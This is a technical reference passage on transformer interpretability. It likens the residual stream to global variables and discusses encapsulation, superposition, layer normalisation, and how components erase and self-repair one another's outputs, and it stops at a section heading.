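# The residual stream and superposition as obstacles to encapsulation in transformers

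## What encapsulation means in software, and what a transformer is made of

In software engineering, encapsulation means hiding a part's internals so that other parts depend on it only through an interface. The interface declares how parts exchange information and fixes what that information means. Large programs are readable mainly because a programmer can check one part and rely on the interfaces of its neighbours without reading the rest of the code.

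The transformer, the neural network design behind today's large language models, has no built-in encapsulation. Its parts all communicate through one list of numbers, the residual stream, to which each part adds its output. Models also represent more properties of the text in that list than it has numbers, which researchers call superposition. Both facts are a problem for mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what a trained network computes. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compare this work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Part of their motive is safety, since developers and users keep discovering behaviours in a model, some of them harmful, years after its training. Programmers can read source code in pieces, but it is much less clear that anyone can read a transformer that way.

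### One program, written two ways

A module is a part of a program that bundles some data with the functions allowed to read or change it. A heating controller shows why an interface is useful. In the version below, the module is a thermometer, and a separate function decides whether to turn on the heating.

```python
class Thermometer:
    def __init__(self):
        self._celsius = 20.0

    def record(self, celsius):
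        if -20 <= celsius <= 45:
            self._celsius = celsius

    def read(self):
        return self._celsius

def heating_needed(thermometer):
    return thermometer.read() < 18
```

Other code reaches the stored number only by calling `record` or `read`, both of which use degrees Celsius. The underscore in `_celsius` marks it as private by convention, but Python does not enforce this. To check `heating_needed`, a reader needs only its two lines and the fact that `read` returns the latest plausible temperature in Celsius.

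The same controller with a global variable, one that any function may change, looks simpler:

```python
temp = 20.0

def record(celsius):
    global temp
    if -20 <= celsius <= 45:
        temp = celsius

def heating_needed():
    return temp < 18

def show_fahrenheit():
    global temp
    temp = temp * 9 / 5 + 32
    print(temp)
```

Suppose the sensor records 15 degrees. `heating_needed` should return true, but if `show_fahrenheit` has run since the reading, `temp` holds 59, which is not below 18, and the heating stays off. The mistake is in a display function unrelated to heating, even though `heating_needed` itself is correct. The only way to rule out other mistakes like this is to read every function in the program and work out the order in which they run. That is quick with three functions but impractical with three thousand.

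In the modular version, a careless colleague can still pass a Fahrenheit number to `record`. The range check would refuse 59 but accept 41, which is 5 degrees Celsius converted to Fahrenheit. However, finding the mistake then means searching only the calls to `record`, not every line that might mention the temperature.

The module also limits how much code has to change when a design decision does. If the programmer decides to store the temperature in whole tenths of a degree, only `Thermometer` needs editing, whereas in the global version every function that uses `temp` does. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, made this the test of a good design. He called the principle information hiding, meaning that each module should hide one design decision that might change. His example was a program that takes lines of text, forms every version of each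 line that can be made by moving words from the front to the back, and prints all the versions in alphabetical order. One design gave each processing step its own module, and all the modules worked on the same stored text, packed four characters to a machine word. Changing the packing therefore meant changing every module. In the other design, only a line-storage module dealt with the packing, and the other modules used it to get characters by line, word and position. Parnas wrote that the step-by-step design "will only be comprehensible as a whole", though he offered this as a subjective judgement.

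Parnas also pointed out that both designs could produce an identical program once assembled. The hiding exists in the description that people use to understand and change the system, and the program runs without it. A neural network could therefore still have a modular description even though the running model uses one big shared vector. But Parnas's students had their modular description before they had a program, while somebody has to find a trained network's description after training, if one exists.

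### The case against global variables

A year after Parnas's paper, William Wulf and Mary Shaw published the classic attack on shared variables, "Global Variable Considered Harmful" (1973). Their central claim, quoted in *Race conditions* (2021), was that non-local variables, which a function uses but does not itself declare, do much to make programs hard to follow. According to the summary in *Global Variables Considered Harmful* on WardsWiki, a programmers' wiki, Wulf and Shaw complained that side effects can be surprising, that programmers cannot stop inner procedures from modifying a variable, and that it is difficult to control who shares what. They also complained that a new declaration can come between a variable's declaration and its use, so that the same name refers to something else.

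*Bidding farewell to globals* (Meyer, 1988) adds that global variables make debugging harder, because an error in one module can spread through them to many others and the symptom can appear far from the cause. Meyer designed a programming language, Eiffel, with no global variables, but he accepted that modules need to share some data. Every window on a screen, for example, needs the position of the same mouse, and he thought that passing this position from function to function through the whole program would be worse than sharing it.

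The textbook warning against global variables overstates the harm of the typical one but is about right for the worst one in a program. *Assessing the Impact of Global Variables on Program Dependence and Dependence Clusters* (Binkley, Harman and colleagues, 2009) examined 849 global variables in 21 C and C++ programs. For each variable, the study removed every dependence that ran through it and recomputed how much of the program each statement was connected to. On average, 97.4% of the dependence remained, and 800 of the variables each accounted for no more than a tenth of it. Only about 30 had a significant effect, but twelve of the 21 programs contained at least one of these. In about a quarter of the programs, a single variable alone caused a large cluster of statements that all depended on one another.

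Some of the harmful variables were tables that the program only read, which bears on the wiki page's objection that a variable nobody can change causes no surprises. In a barcode generator, a table of encoders tied the code for all the encoders into one cluster, because automatic analysis could not establish that each run uses only one of them. A person who knew what the program was for could have separated them at once. Shared state can make parts of a program look dependent on each other when they never affect each other in use, and the code alone is not enough to tell whether they do.

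### Two ways of living with shared state

In the 1970s, Carnegie Mellon University developed Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding system deliberately built around shared state. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, describes a set of independent programs called "knowledge sources", each with one kind of expertise, such as recognising syllables or parsing phrases. They never called one another, but communicated through a global database, the blackboard, where any of them could post a hypothesis about the recording or modify an existing one. For instance, a word recogniser would start when new syllable hypotheses appeared, and post candidate words.

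The developers reported that the system stayed orderly, though by Wulf and Shaw's standards it should have been a mess. Different people could write and test knowledge sources separately, and the team tried out alternative configurations by inserting some and removing others. This was possible because entries had a standard form that made their meaning clear, even though anyone could write on the blackboard. Each entry sat at a declared level (syllable, word, phrase) and carried a label from a fixed set, the stretch of time it covered and a credibility rating.

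Hearsay-II's design had drawbacks. Most knowledge sources kept private data structures for their internal work, and attempts to move that work onto the blackboard either failed or made the system intolerably slow. Harpy, a rival that compiled all its knowledge into a single network of states, was faster and more accurate than Hearsay-II on the same test data. Erman and colleagues attributed this partly to Harpy's more extensive tuning and partly to the efficiency of compiling all the knowledge together.

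Separation logic can instead be used to prove that a change in one part of memory doesn't affect another. In this logic, {P} C {Q} means that if P is true of memory before the command C runs, Q is true once it finishes. P ∗ F means that memory splits into two disjoint parts, with P true of one and F true of the other. The frame rule lets us infer {P ∗ F} C {Q ∗ F} from {P} C {Q}, provided C modifies no variable that appears in F. In an example from the course notes *Software Specification*, a proof that a command changes the cell at x from 0 to 2 still holds when there is another cell at y, whose value stays the same. Reynolds, in *Separation Logic*, shows that without the rule, a proof about reversing one linked list has to state that the list shares no memory with any other list, and this statement grows with every list in the program. O'Hearn (2019), in a later survey also titled *Separation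 Logic*, reports that Infer, a bug-finding tool built on these ideas, catches thousands of bugs a month at Facebook. The frame rule requires the two parts of memory to be disjoint, as any two different cells are, whereas two different directions in a vector can overlap slightly.

### Four requirements for an interface

These cases suggest four things to ask of anything that is supposed to serve as an interface:

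- Limited access: only known parts read or write the value.
- Non-interference: writes elsewhere leave the value alone.
- Stable meaning: the value means the same in every context.
- Substitution: one can swap a part for another that honours the same interface, and the rest still works.

This list was drawn up for this reference and is not a software engineering standard. It is useful because a system can meet some of the four requirements and fail others. The global `temp` fails on limited access, since any function may assign to it. It fails on stable meaning, because 41 can mean a heatwave or a cold night depending on which function ran last. It also fails on substitution, because changing `record` to store tenths of a degree would break every function that reads `temp`. Yet it does well on non-interference, because assigning to another variable leaves `temp` unchanged. Ordinary software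 violates that requirement mainly through bugs such as the one Meyer mentions, in which a faulty array reference overwrites unrelated data. Hearsay-II gave up limited access altogether but kept stable meaning, and the ease of adding and removing knowledge sources suggests that it kept much of substitution too.

A compiler can enforce some of these requirements, but nothing enforces any of them in a trained network, so researchers have to measure how far the network meets each one.

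### What a transformer is made of

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, called a token. Common words are usually one token each, and rarer words are split into several. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is one of the models whose internals researchers have studied most. It has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The model first replaces each token with a vector of 768 numbers from a lookup table, a step called embedding. It also adds a vector that encodes the token's position in the text.

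From then on the model keeps one such vector at every token position. These vectors make up the residual stream, and each has d dimensions, where d is the stream width. Elhage and colleagues put d in the hundreds for small models and up to tens of thousands for large ones. A stack of layers updates the vectors by addition. Each layer consists of an attention sublayer followed by an MLP sublayer. GPT-2 small has 12 layers and GPT-3 has 96.

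Attention layers move information between positions. Each contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and independently of one another. At position i, a head does the following, where x stands for the stream vector and each W for a matrix of numbers fixed in training:

1. It computes a query from its own position, W_Q x_i, and a key from each position j up to and including its own, W_K x_j.
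2. It takes the dot product of the query with each key and converts the results into positive weights A_ij that add up to 1. A high weight means that position i "attends" to position j.
3. It computes a value at each position, W_V x_j, and averages the values using those weights.
4. It multiplies the average by an output matrix, W_O, and adds the result to the stream at position i.

The queries and keys determine which positions a head reads from, and the values and the output matrix determine what it copies from them. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are separable. A head that puts a weight of 0.95 on the token "Mary" will mostly copy from that position, but the matrices that set this weight are different from the ones that determine whether it copies, say, the name itself or the fact that the word is a name. Queries, keys and values are much shorter than the stream vector, often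 64 or 128 numbers, so a head can read only a small part of what the stream holds.

MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each position separately. They consist of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. GPT-2 small has 3,072 per layer. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream at a position, applies a fixed function that maps most negative values to nearly zero, and adds its output vector, scaled by the result, to the stream. Here, "component" means an attention head, an MLP layer or a single MLP neuron.

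The output step, or unembedding, turns the final vector at each position into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities. To show what the layers contribute, Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with none. It embeds a token and immediately unembeds it, so it can at best learn which tokens tend to follow a given token, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

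Training determines what each component does, without anyone assigning it a job. It starts from random matrices and repeatedly adjusts all of them together so that the model gives higher probability to the tokens that came next in a huge body of text. It rewards good predictions, whether or not the resulting model has parts that a person could describe separately.

### Features, and tools for finding them

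A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as the text being in French or the current token being somebody's name. Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in the stream, and its strength as the dot product of the stream vector with that direction. In two dimensions, a stream vector of (3, 4) and a feature direction of (0.6, 0.8) give a strength of 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. The working assumption that features are directions has a good deal of support, but it may not hold for all of them.

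No label says which directions a model uses, and unlike `_celsius` they rarely line up with single numbers in the vector. One tool for finding candidates is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. This is a separate, small network, which researchers train on activations, the numbers that a model produces internally as it runs. Given an activation vector x, the SAE has to rewrite it approximately as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

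where b is a constant vector, the d's are a dictionary of directions that stays the same for all inputs, and the f's are strengths that the SAE computes afresh for each x. The dictionary is large, often many times larger than d. Training penalises the error of the reconstruction and, in the usual designs, also limits or penalises how many of the f's differ from zero, so each vector becomes a sum of a few dictionary entries. Researchers then look at the texts that activate an entry and try to name it. An entry that lights up on French text is evidence that the activations contain that information. It is weaker evidence that the model does anything with it.

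Patching addresses that gap. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, saves an internal value from one run, inserts it at the same place in the other, and observes how the output changes. The value can range from the whole stream vector at one position to its component along one direction. A programmer does much the same when overwriting a variable in a debugger to see which behaviour depends on it. If the output changes, the patched value had a causal effect on it. If it doesn't, the value may be irrelevant, or another component may have compensated for the change.

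### Two test behaviours

Many experiments on transformers study one of two simple behaviours, because each has an unambiguous right answer that the model cannot compute from the last token alone.

Induction is copying what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. If a text contains "Vernon Dursley" and, some lines later, "Vernon" again, a model that performs induction raises the probability of "Dursley". Induction works even on random tokens, so after "7 K 4 Q 7" the prediction is "K". Elhage and colleagues named the heads responsible "induction heads" and found them only in models with at least two attention layers, because one head has to act before the other. A head in an earlier layer writes to the stream, at each position, which token came just before it. An induction head in a later layer then looks for a position where that record matches the current token, and copies the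 token there. Because the induction head depends on what the earlier head wrote, the pair is about the smallest example of two components that need an interface.

The indirect-object task uses sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary". A model can predict this by identifying which name occurs twice and choosing the other one. Researchers score the model by subtracting the logit of "John" from the logit of "Mary", so a positive score means the model rates "Mary" as more likely.

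The task also suits patching, because changing the second "John" to "Mary" reverses the correct answer and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. A researcher can take one head's output at the final position of the altered sentence, insert it into the run on the original, and measure how far the score falls. A large fall means that the head's output helps determine which name the model picks, but it does not show how that output encodes the choice or which later components read it.

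## How components read from and write to the residual stream

To write the residual stream's additive updates as a formula, count each attention or MLP sublayer as one step, and let x_l be the stream vector at some position before step l. The vector after that step is

x_(l+1) = x_l + output_l(x_l)

For an attention step the output also depends on the vectors at earlier positions, which the formula leaves out to stay short. Applying it over and over, starting from the embedding x_0, gives

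x_n = x_0 + output_0(x_0) + output_1(x_1) + … + output_(n−1)(x_(n−1))

The residual stream is a running total of the embedding and everything that components have written since. Elhage and colleagues show that each attention layer's term is a sum of one term per head. Most implementations stack the heads' results and multiply the stack by one large output matrix, but this gives the same vector as multiplying each head's result by its own block of the matrix and adding the products. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so its final vector at a position is, leaving aside some constants, a sum of 157 terms: the embedding, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs.

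Although the sum is exact, the model isn't linear. Each component's output is a nonlinear function of the total so far, so changing an early term can alter all the later ones.

### Reading, and the connections it creates

A component reads the stream by multiplying it by a matrix of input weights. Each row of the matrix is a direction, and each output is the dot product of the stream vector with one of these directions. An MLP neuron has one row, so it reads one number. A head of width 64 reads 64 numbers each for its queries, keys and values.

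In GPT-2 small, a head's value matrix maps the 768-dimensional stream to 64 dimensions, so it ignores at least 704 dimensions, and anything written only in those leaves the values unchanged. Each head's output is likewise a combination of the 64 columns of its output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that two heads can therefore easily use separate subspaces and never interact. However, 768 dimensions have room for only twelve mutually orthogonal 64-dimensional subspaces, enough for the heads in just one of the model's twelve layers. If the subspaces were placed at random, a vector written by one head would on average have a twelfth of its squared length in the subspace that another head's value matrix reads. An MLP layer as a whole can read the entire stream, since its 3,072 neurons have far more input directions than the stream has dimensions.

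Suppose an earlier component computes a list of numbers a and writes W_O a to the stream. A later component with input matrix W_I then reads

W_I (W_O a + everything else) = (W_I W_O) a + W_I (everything else)

Elhage and colleagues call the product W_I W_O the virtual weights between the two components. It acts like a direct connection from the earlier component to the later one, even if many layers lie between them, but the model doesn't store this matrix. For two neurons, it is a single number, the dot product of the earlier neuron's write direction and the later neuron's read direction. If the information has to move to another position, an attention head carries it there, and the product also includes that head's value and output matrices.

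Two MLP layers of GPT-2 small have 3,072 × 3,072 virtual weights between them, about 9.4 million, and the model has 66 pairs of MLP layers. That makes roughly 620 million neuron-to-neuron connections in a model with about 124 million parameters, so training cannot set each connection separately. A slight change in one neuron's output direction changes its connections to all neurons in later layers. Functions in ordinary software interact only if a programmer writes a call or gives them a shared variable, but two neurons in different layers are connected by default unless the earlier one's output direction is exactly orthogonal to the later one's input direction.

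### Two writers and a reader in three dimensions

A stream with only three dimensions is enough to show what sharing does. Component A writes 2 along the direction (1, 0, 0), and component B writes 1 along (0.6, 0.8, 0). The stream then holds

2 × (1, 0, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (2.6, 0.8, 0)

If a later component reads A's value along A's direction, (1, 0, 0), it gets 2.6, of which 0.6 comes from B. If it reads along (0.8, −0.6, 0) instead, B contributes 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0, and the component gets 1.6, all of it from A but a fifth less than A's value of 2. Multiplying the result by 1.25 would restore the 2, but it would also amplify whatever else the component picks up along that direction.

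If a third component, C, writes along (0, 0.6, 0.8), one direction is still at right angles to both B and C, roughly (0.73, −0.55, 0.41), and reading along it gives 1.46. If a fourth component, D, then writes along (0, 0, 1), no direction in three dimensions is at right angles to B, C and D. In general, a reader in a stream of width d can shut out at most d − 1 writers with linearly independent directions, and it usually loses more of the signal with each one.

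A cannot isolate its own output. The author of a software module decides who may touch its data, but here isolation depends on each reader's weights, which have to fit the directions of all the writers it needs to ignore. Suppose further training turns B's direction to (0, 1, 0). B is now at right angles to A, so a reader along (1, 0, 0) would get exactly 2. But the reader along (0.8, −0.6, 0), which used to ignore B, now gets 1.6 − 0.6 = 1, even though neither A nor the reader has changed.

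### More neurons than dimensions

In a real model, the spare dimensions should run out early. Elhage and colleagues count about four MLP neurons per stream dimension in each layer, so at layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the dimensions by 100 to 1. Those neurons have to pass information through a single vector to the later layers, which contain another 100 neurons per dimension.

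The number of neurons per residual stream dimension has grown since 2021. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 61 layers and a residual stream of 7,168 dimensions. Each MLP layer consists of 385 small networks, called experts, with 3,072 neurons each. That is 165 neurons per dimension in every layer, or nearly 5,000 after 30 layers. But the model uses only seven experts per layer for any one token. Counting only those, there are about 90 neurons per dimension after 30 layers, which is close to the 2021 figure.

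The argument counts every component that could write to the stream, but many are inactive at any given moment, since a neuron whose activation is near zero writes almost nothing. Elhage and colleagues also found that in models with a wide stream, the token embeddings and unembeddings mostly use a relatively small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves the rest free for other components. However, the weights a component uses to read from the stream are the same for every token and have to work whichever neurons are active, so inactive neurons still limit which directions are safe to read.

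Developers have begun to widen the stream for much the same reason. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GHC*, describe the ordinary stream as an information bottleneck, because the outputs of all earlier layers are squeezed into a vector no wider than any one of them. One remedy is a design called Hyper-Connections, which keeps several parallel streams at each position. DeepSeek-V4 has four, and updates them by

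X_(l+1) = B X_l + C output_l(A X_l)

where X_l is the stack of four stream vectors. The four weights in A combine the streams into a single input of ordinary width, the four weights in C add scaled copies of the layer's output back to each stream, and the 4 × 4 matrix B mixes the streams with one another. The model computes all these weights afresh for each token. DeepSeek-AI forces the entries of B to be non-negative, with every row and column summing to 1, because training often became unstable without this.

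Using four streams adds capacity but hardly improves the separation between layers. Each layer still reads a mixture of all four, and in DeepSeek-V4 the weights in A are always above zero, so no layer can completely exclude a stream. B also moves information between streams, so what a layer writes to one need not stay there. Li and colleagues object to the narrow reading and writing because of its effect on performance, not separation. They let separate groups of heads or neurons read their own mixtures and write back with their own weights. In a 13-billion-parameter model, this lowered the average prediction loss to 1.678, compared with 1.690 for four streams with the usual narrow access and 1.705 for a single stream. They call these routes "interfaces", but the word refers only to how much information can pass through, and nothing fixes what that information means.

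*Ablate and Rescue* (2026), a study of multi-stream models, notes that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not transfer directly to models with several. Much of what researchers know about how components share a stream comes from single-stream models like GPT-2.

### The stream has no natural axes

In theory, an individual coordinate of the stream, such as the 138th, has no special meaning, unlike a memory address, where a programmer can look up what is stored. If we multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by a rotation R, and every matrix that reads from it by the inverse of R, each stream vector x becomes Rx, and each reading stays the same because (W R⁻¹)(R x) = W x. The numbers in the stream change, but the model computes the same function, apart from a small complication in some forms of layer normalisation. If nothing in training favours the axes, each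 feature should be spread thinly over all the coordinates.

Trained models have some preferred axes anyway. Tim Dettmers had reported that in large transformers a few coordinates hold values up to 20 times larger than any other. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause in a 200-million-parameter model with a stream width of 1,280. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 coordinates reached values above 6 or below −6 somewhere in the test text. As a more general measure, they used kurtosis, which rises when a few values are far more extreme than the rest and should be about 3 if features point in random directions. The stream's kurtosis was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when they randomly rotated the same vectors.

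They then ruled out two explanations. Outliers still appeared when they replaced standard layer normalisation, which treats the axes slightly differently from other directions, with a version that does not. They also tested whether keeping large and small values apart helps the model because computer arithmetic rounds each coordinate separately. Rotating a finished model's weights barely changed its loss, and models trained with random rotations between the stream and the layers learned just as well as the original, with no outliers in the stream itself. The special axes are therefore an unnecessary side effect of training. The most likely remaining cause was Adam, the usual training algorithm, because it adjusts the step size for each stored number separately.

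Diego Caples and Rob Neuhaus tested this directly in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*. They trained the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories twice, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent, which treats all directions alike. The kurtosis ended more than 100 above the expected value with Adam, but stayed close to it throughout training with gradient descent. This is strong evidence about a small model, although gradient descent needed about sixteen times as many steps to reach the same loss. DeepSeek-AI trained most of DeepSeek-V4's weights with a different algorithm, Muon, so the same outliers may not appear there.

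A few dozen of the stream's 1,280 coordinates are unusual, but they don't show where the model stores each piece of information. Researchers still have to search among all possible directions to find it.

### Layer normalisation ties every reading to every write

In the three-dimensional example, a reader at right angles to a write was unaffected by it. In nearly all real language models that is only approximately true, because a step called layer normalisation rescales the stream vector before each component reads it:

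LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ) / σ + β

Here μ is the mean of the d numbers in x, and σ is their standard deviation, √((1/d) Σ(x_i − μ)² + ε), with a tiny constant ε to prevent division by zero. The vectors γ and β are fixed after training, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. A common variant, RMSNorm, leaves out the subtraction of μ. As Elhage and colleagues explain, everything in the formula can be merged into the weights of whichever component reads next, except the division by σ, because σ depends on what is in the stream at that moment.

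Every write can change σ, including writes in directions orthogonal to the reader's. With RMSNorm and without γ, the earlier reader along (0.8, −0.6, 0) gets 1.6 / 1.15 = 1.39 before B writes, when the stream is (2, 0, 0) and σ is √(4/3), or 1.15. After B writes, the stream is (2.6, 0.8, 0) and σ is 1.57, so the reading falls by about a quarter, to 1.02, even though B added nothing along the reader's direction.

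A single write usually matters much less than this in a full-sized model. If the 157 terms in GPT-2 small's final vector were all equally long and at right angles to each other, removing one would change σ by about 0.3%. But σ divides every term, so ignoring even small changes to it can mislead researchers. They commonly estimate a head's direct contribution to a logit by holding σ at its recorded value, which lets them treat the contribution as one term in a sum. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared this estimate with the effect of actually subtracting the head's output from GPT-2 small's final stream. Averaged over all heads, the estimates were off by 49% of the true effect's size. A likely reason is that removing one head also rescales all the other contributions to the logit, which together are far larger than the head's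 own.

The same study suggests that models hardly need this coupling. For every size of GPT-2, Baroni and colleagues replaced σ with a constant in one normalisation step at a time, training the model a little further after each replacement. Replacing all of them at once broke the model. In the largest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the loss rose by only about 0.03 on most text, although the model became extremely overconfident on a few unusual sequences. In the versions without normalisation, the estimate of a head's direct effect is exact. The amount of extra training grew more slowly than model size, so the procedure may well work on larger models. But the models people use today still have their normalisation steps, so every write in them can affect every later read.

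### How far the comparison with global variables holds

The residual stream looks a lot like the global `temp` in the heating controller, but it behaves differently in three respects.

Components add to the stream and never assign to it, but they can still replace earlier values, because a component can read a value before adding to it. `show_fahrenheit` could have replaced 15 degrees with 59 by reading t = 15 and adding 0.8t + 32, which is 44. A component can also erase a value by reading it and adding its negative, and some components in trained models do seem to erase what others wrote. Addition does make the model easier to study. After `show_fahrenheit` has run, `temp` contains no trace of the original 15, whereas a researcher who records each component's output can split the final stream vector into its 157 terms and see where any part of it came from.

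Each component receives only the sum of the earlier outputs. If A writes 2 and B writes 0.6, a later component receives 2.6, with no record of the separate contributions. A recent design called attention residuals keeps the earlier outputs separate. As *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes it, each sublayer compares a learned query with every earlier output and takes a weighted average of those outputs as its input. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) therefore calls the past outputs "individually addressable". The model has to keep them all in memory, so a version that uses less memory stores one summary for each block of neighbouring sublayers. An address identifies the sublayer or block that produced a vector, but a component still has to extract the relevant information from that vector.

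The second difference is that a transformer's layers always run in the same order, whereas anyone debugging the controller had to work out whether `show_fahrenheit` ran before or after `heating_needed`. A component's output at one position can reach only later layers, either at that position or, through attention, at later positions. If a head in layer 5 reads the wrong thing, the cause can't be in layer 8, at least within a single pass through the model.

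The order of the layers only superficially resembles the limited access that a module provides, because it hides nothing from components that come later. A module restricts which code can use its data, no matter how late that code runs. In GPT-2 small, counting heads and whole MLP layers as components, the order of the layers rules out slightly more than half of the possible direct connections. That leaves about 11,300 pairs in which the first component's output can reach the second.

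Components don't make equal use of everything in the stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* identifies a direction for each token in the vocabulary. A small change to the stream along that direction makes the model more likely to produce the token, immediately or later, on average over a thousand prompts. In the middle layers, the next MLP layer amplified these directions about ten times as much as random ones, while it amplified the directions that individual neurons write along about as much as random ones. These figures come from feeding in one direction at a time, so they could differ when the stream is full. The paper also identifies a small set of heads that copy this word-related content between positions. Switching off the 1% of heads that did this most strongly reduced the model's rate of reporting a concept inserted into its stream from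 54% to 9%, while switching off random heads in the same layers did not cause a comparable drop. Part of the stream's content therefore seems to be available to many components in a common format, rather like the hypotheses on Hearsay-II's blackboard, but most of what components write is not shared in this way.

The third difference is that locations in the stream have no names, which makes the stream harder to work with than a global variable. A text search for `temp` finds exactly the functions that mention it. To find which components could read or write a direction, a researcher has to multiply the direction by the input and output matrices of every component. Nearly all the results will be nonzero, because exact right angles are rare. The researcher therefore gets a list of almost every component, ranked by strength, and must choose a cutoff.

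## How components erase and compensate for one another's output

Elhage and colleagues saw hints in the weights of trained models that some components erase what others have written. Certain MLP neurons have output weights that point almost directly opposite to their input weights, so when active they subtract some of what they read. Some attention heads attend mainly to their own position, and their combined value and output matrices have large negative eigenvalues, so they read certain directions and write them back with the sign reversed. Elhage and colleagues suggested that these components might perform "memory management", clearing space in a crowded stream, and that the deletion might happen only in some contexts. Finding out what a component actually erases requires running the model, because the weights show only what it could erase.

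### Erasure in a four-layer model

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a small language model with four layers, eight heads per layer and a stream width of 512. To track how much of a component's output b is still present in a later stream vector a, they used the projection ratio

PR(a, b) = (a · b) / (b · b)

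which is 1 if the output is fully present and 0 if nothing is left of it. For one head in the first layer, the ratio rises to about 1 when the head writes, stays there through the second layer, and drops to 0.12 after the attention heads of the third. Six of the eight heads in that third layer write in the opposite direction. Together they typically remove about 91% of the first head's output.

Opposite outputs alone don't prove erasure, because the first head and the other six might be reacting separately to something else in the text. So the researchers subtracted the first head's output from the vector that the six heads use to compute their values, but left that output in the stream. The erasure nearly vanished, and the ratio after the third layer's attention was 0.91. The six heads therefore depend on what the first one wrote. The experiment did not test whether they free up room for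 anything, and it covered only one head in one small model.

Erasure can mislead anyone who reads a component's output in isolation. Direct logit attribution estimates a head's direct contribution to a logit and ignores everything that later components do. For the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", it gives the erased head a high score for favouring "bottom" over "top", because the head's output happens to line up with the unembedding directions of a few tokens, including "bottom". But the score hardly changed when Janiak and colleagues gave the head unrelated text as input, so it can't reflect anything the head computed from the prompt. Other heads with high scores lost them under the same test. On ordinary training text, the six erasing heads cancelled about 61% of the erased head's apparent contribution on average.

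### Cancellation in larger models

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared each layer's total output with the next layer's in seven families of open models. In five of them (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), neighbouring layers write in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If the two output vectors have the same length, the second layer removes about a fifth of what the first wrote. Layers further apart show no opposition on average. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models don't show this pattern, so research on GPT-2 may understate how much layers in other models cancel each other's output.

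The opposition is a learned response to the previous layer. In OLMo 7B, it was absent after 5% of pretraining and visible by 21%. When Patrawala and colleagues doubled one layer's contribution to the next layer's input, the next layer opposed it more strongly, and the response was roughly linear. The next layer also responded selectively, cancelling some of the most prominent directions in the earlier output almost completely and strengthening others by about half.

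Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer writes several possible interpretations of a token and the next layer, which has more context, removes the wrong ones. For instance, a layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million" at the end of "1,808,202", and the next might erase all but "million". They did not test this idea, but it explains the timing of the erasure better than memory management does, because a component that only needed to free space could wait until several layers had used the information.

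Components also make large opposing contributions to a model's final prediction. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) added up what neurons and attention channels contribute to the logit of the predicted token in 18 models. For every 1 unit of net result, contributions typically totaled about 8 units in favor of the token and 7 against it. Not all of this cancellation is erasure, since contributions can cancel without one component reading the other. Still, when most of the sum cancels, it is hard to predict the outcome from a single component's contribution.

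### Self-repair

Researchers often measure a component's importance by ablation. They replace its output with zero, its average, or its output on unrelated text, and see how much worse the model does. Erasure distorts this measurement. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a component P that adds some amount to a logit, and a later component N that reads P's output and subtracts 70% of it. If P adds 1, N subtracts 0.7. Removing P also stops N's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. This kind of compensation is called self-repair, and it can also happen when a later component begins to do the missing component's job.

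In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) observed both erasure and compensation in a version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla with 32 layers and 7 billion parameters. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts and recorded how the direct contributions of all later layers to the model's top answer changed. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. They named this effect after the Hydra, the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Meanwhile, late MLP layers that normally push the top answer down pushed it down less.

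In the middle layers, where these effects were strongest, they restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23, one of these middle layers, the size of the removed contribution explained 92% of the variation in the compensation. Nearly all of that compensation came from MLP layers reducing the logit by less than they otherwise would. Earlier researchers had suspected that such compensation was caused by dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but this model was trained without it.

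Rushing and Nanda studied single heads instead of whole layers, and ordinary text instead of factual prompts, using a million tokens for most of their models. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by 0.2, the repair is 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of every model they tried showed some repair, but it was incomplete on average and very erratic. It ranged from almost none on some tokens to more than the head's original contribution on others, where ablating the head raised the correct token's logit.

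Much of the repair in the last MLP layer came from a handful of neurons, which differed from prompt to prompt. These neurons had typically been erasing the head's contribution and now erased less of it. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens examined. A short, fixed list of the components that depend on this head would therefore be wrong most of the time.

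### The share due to layer normalisation

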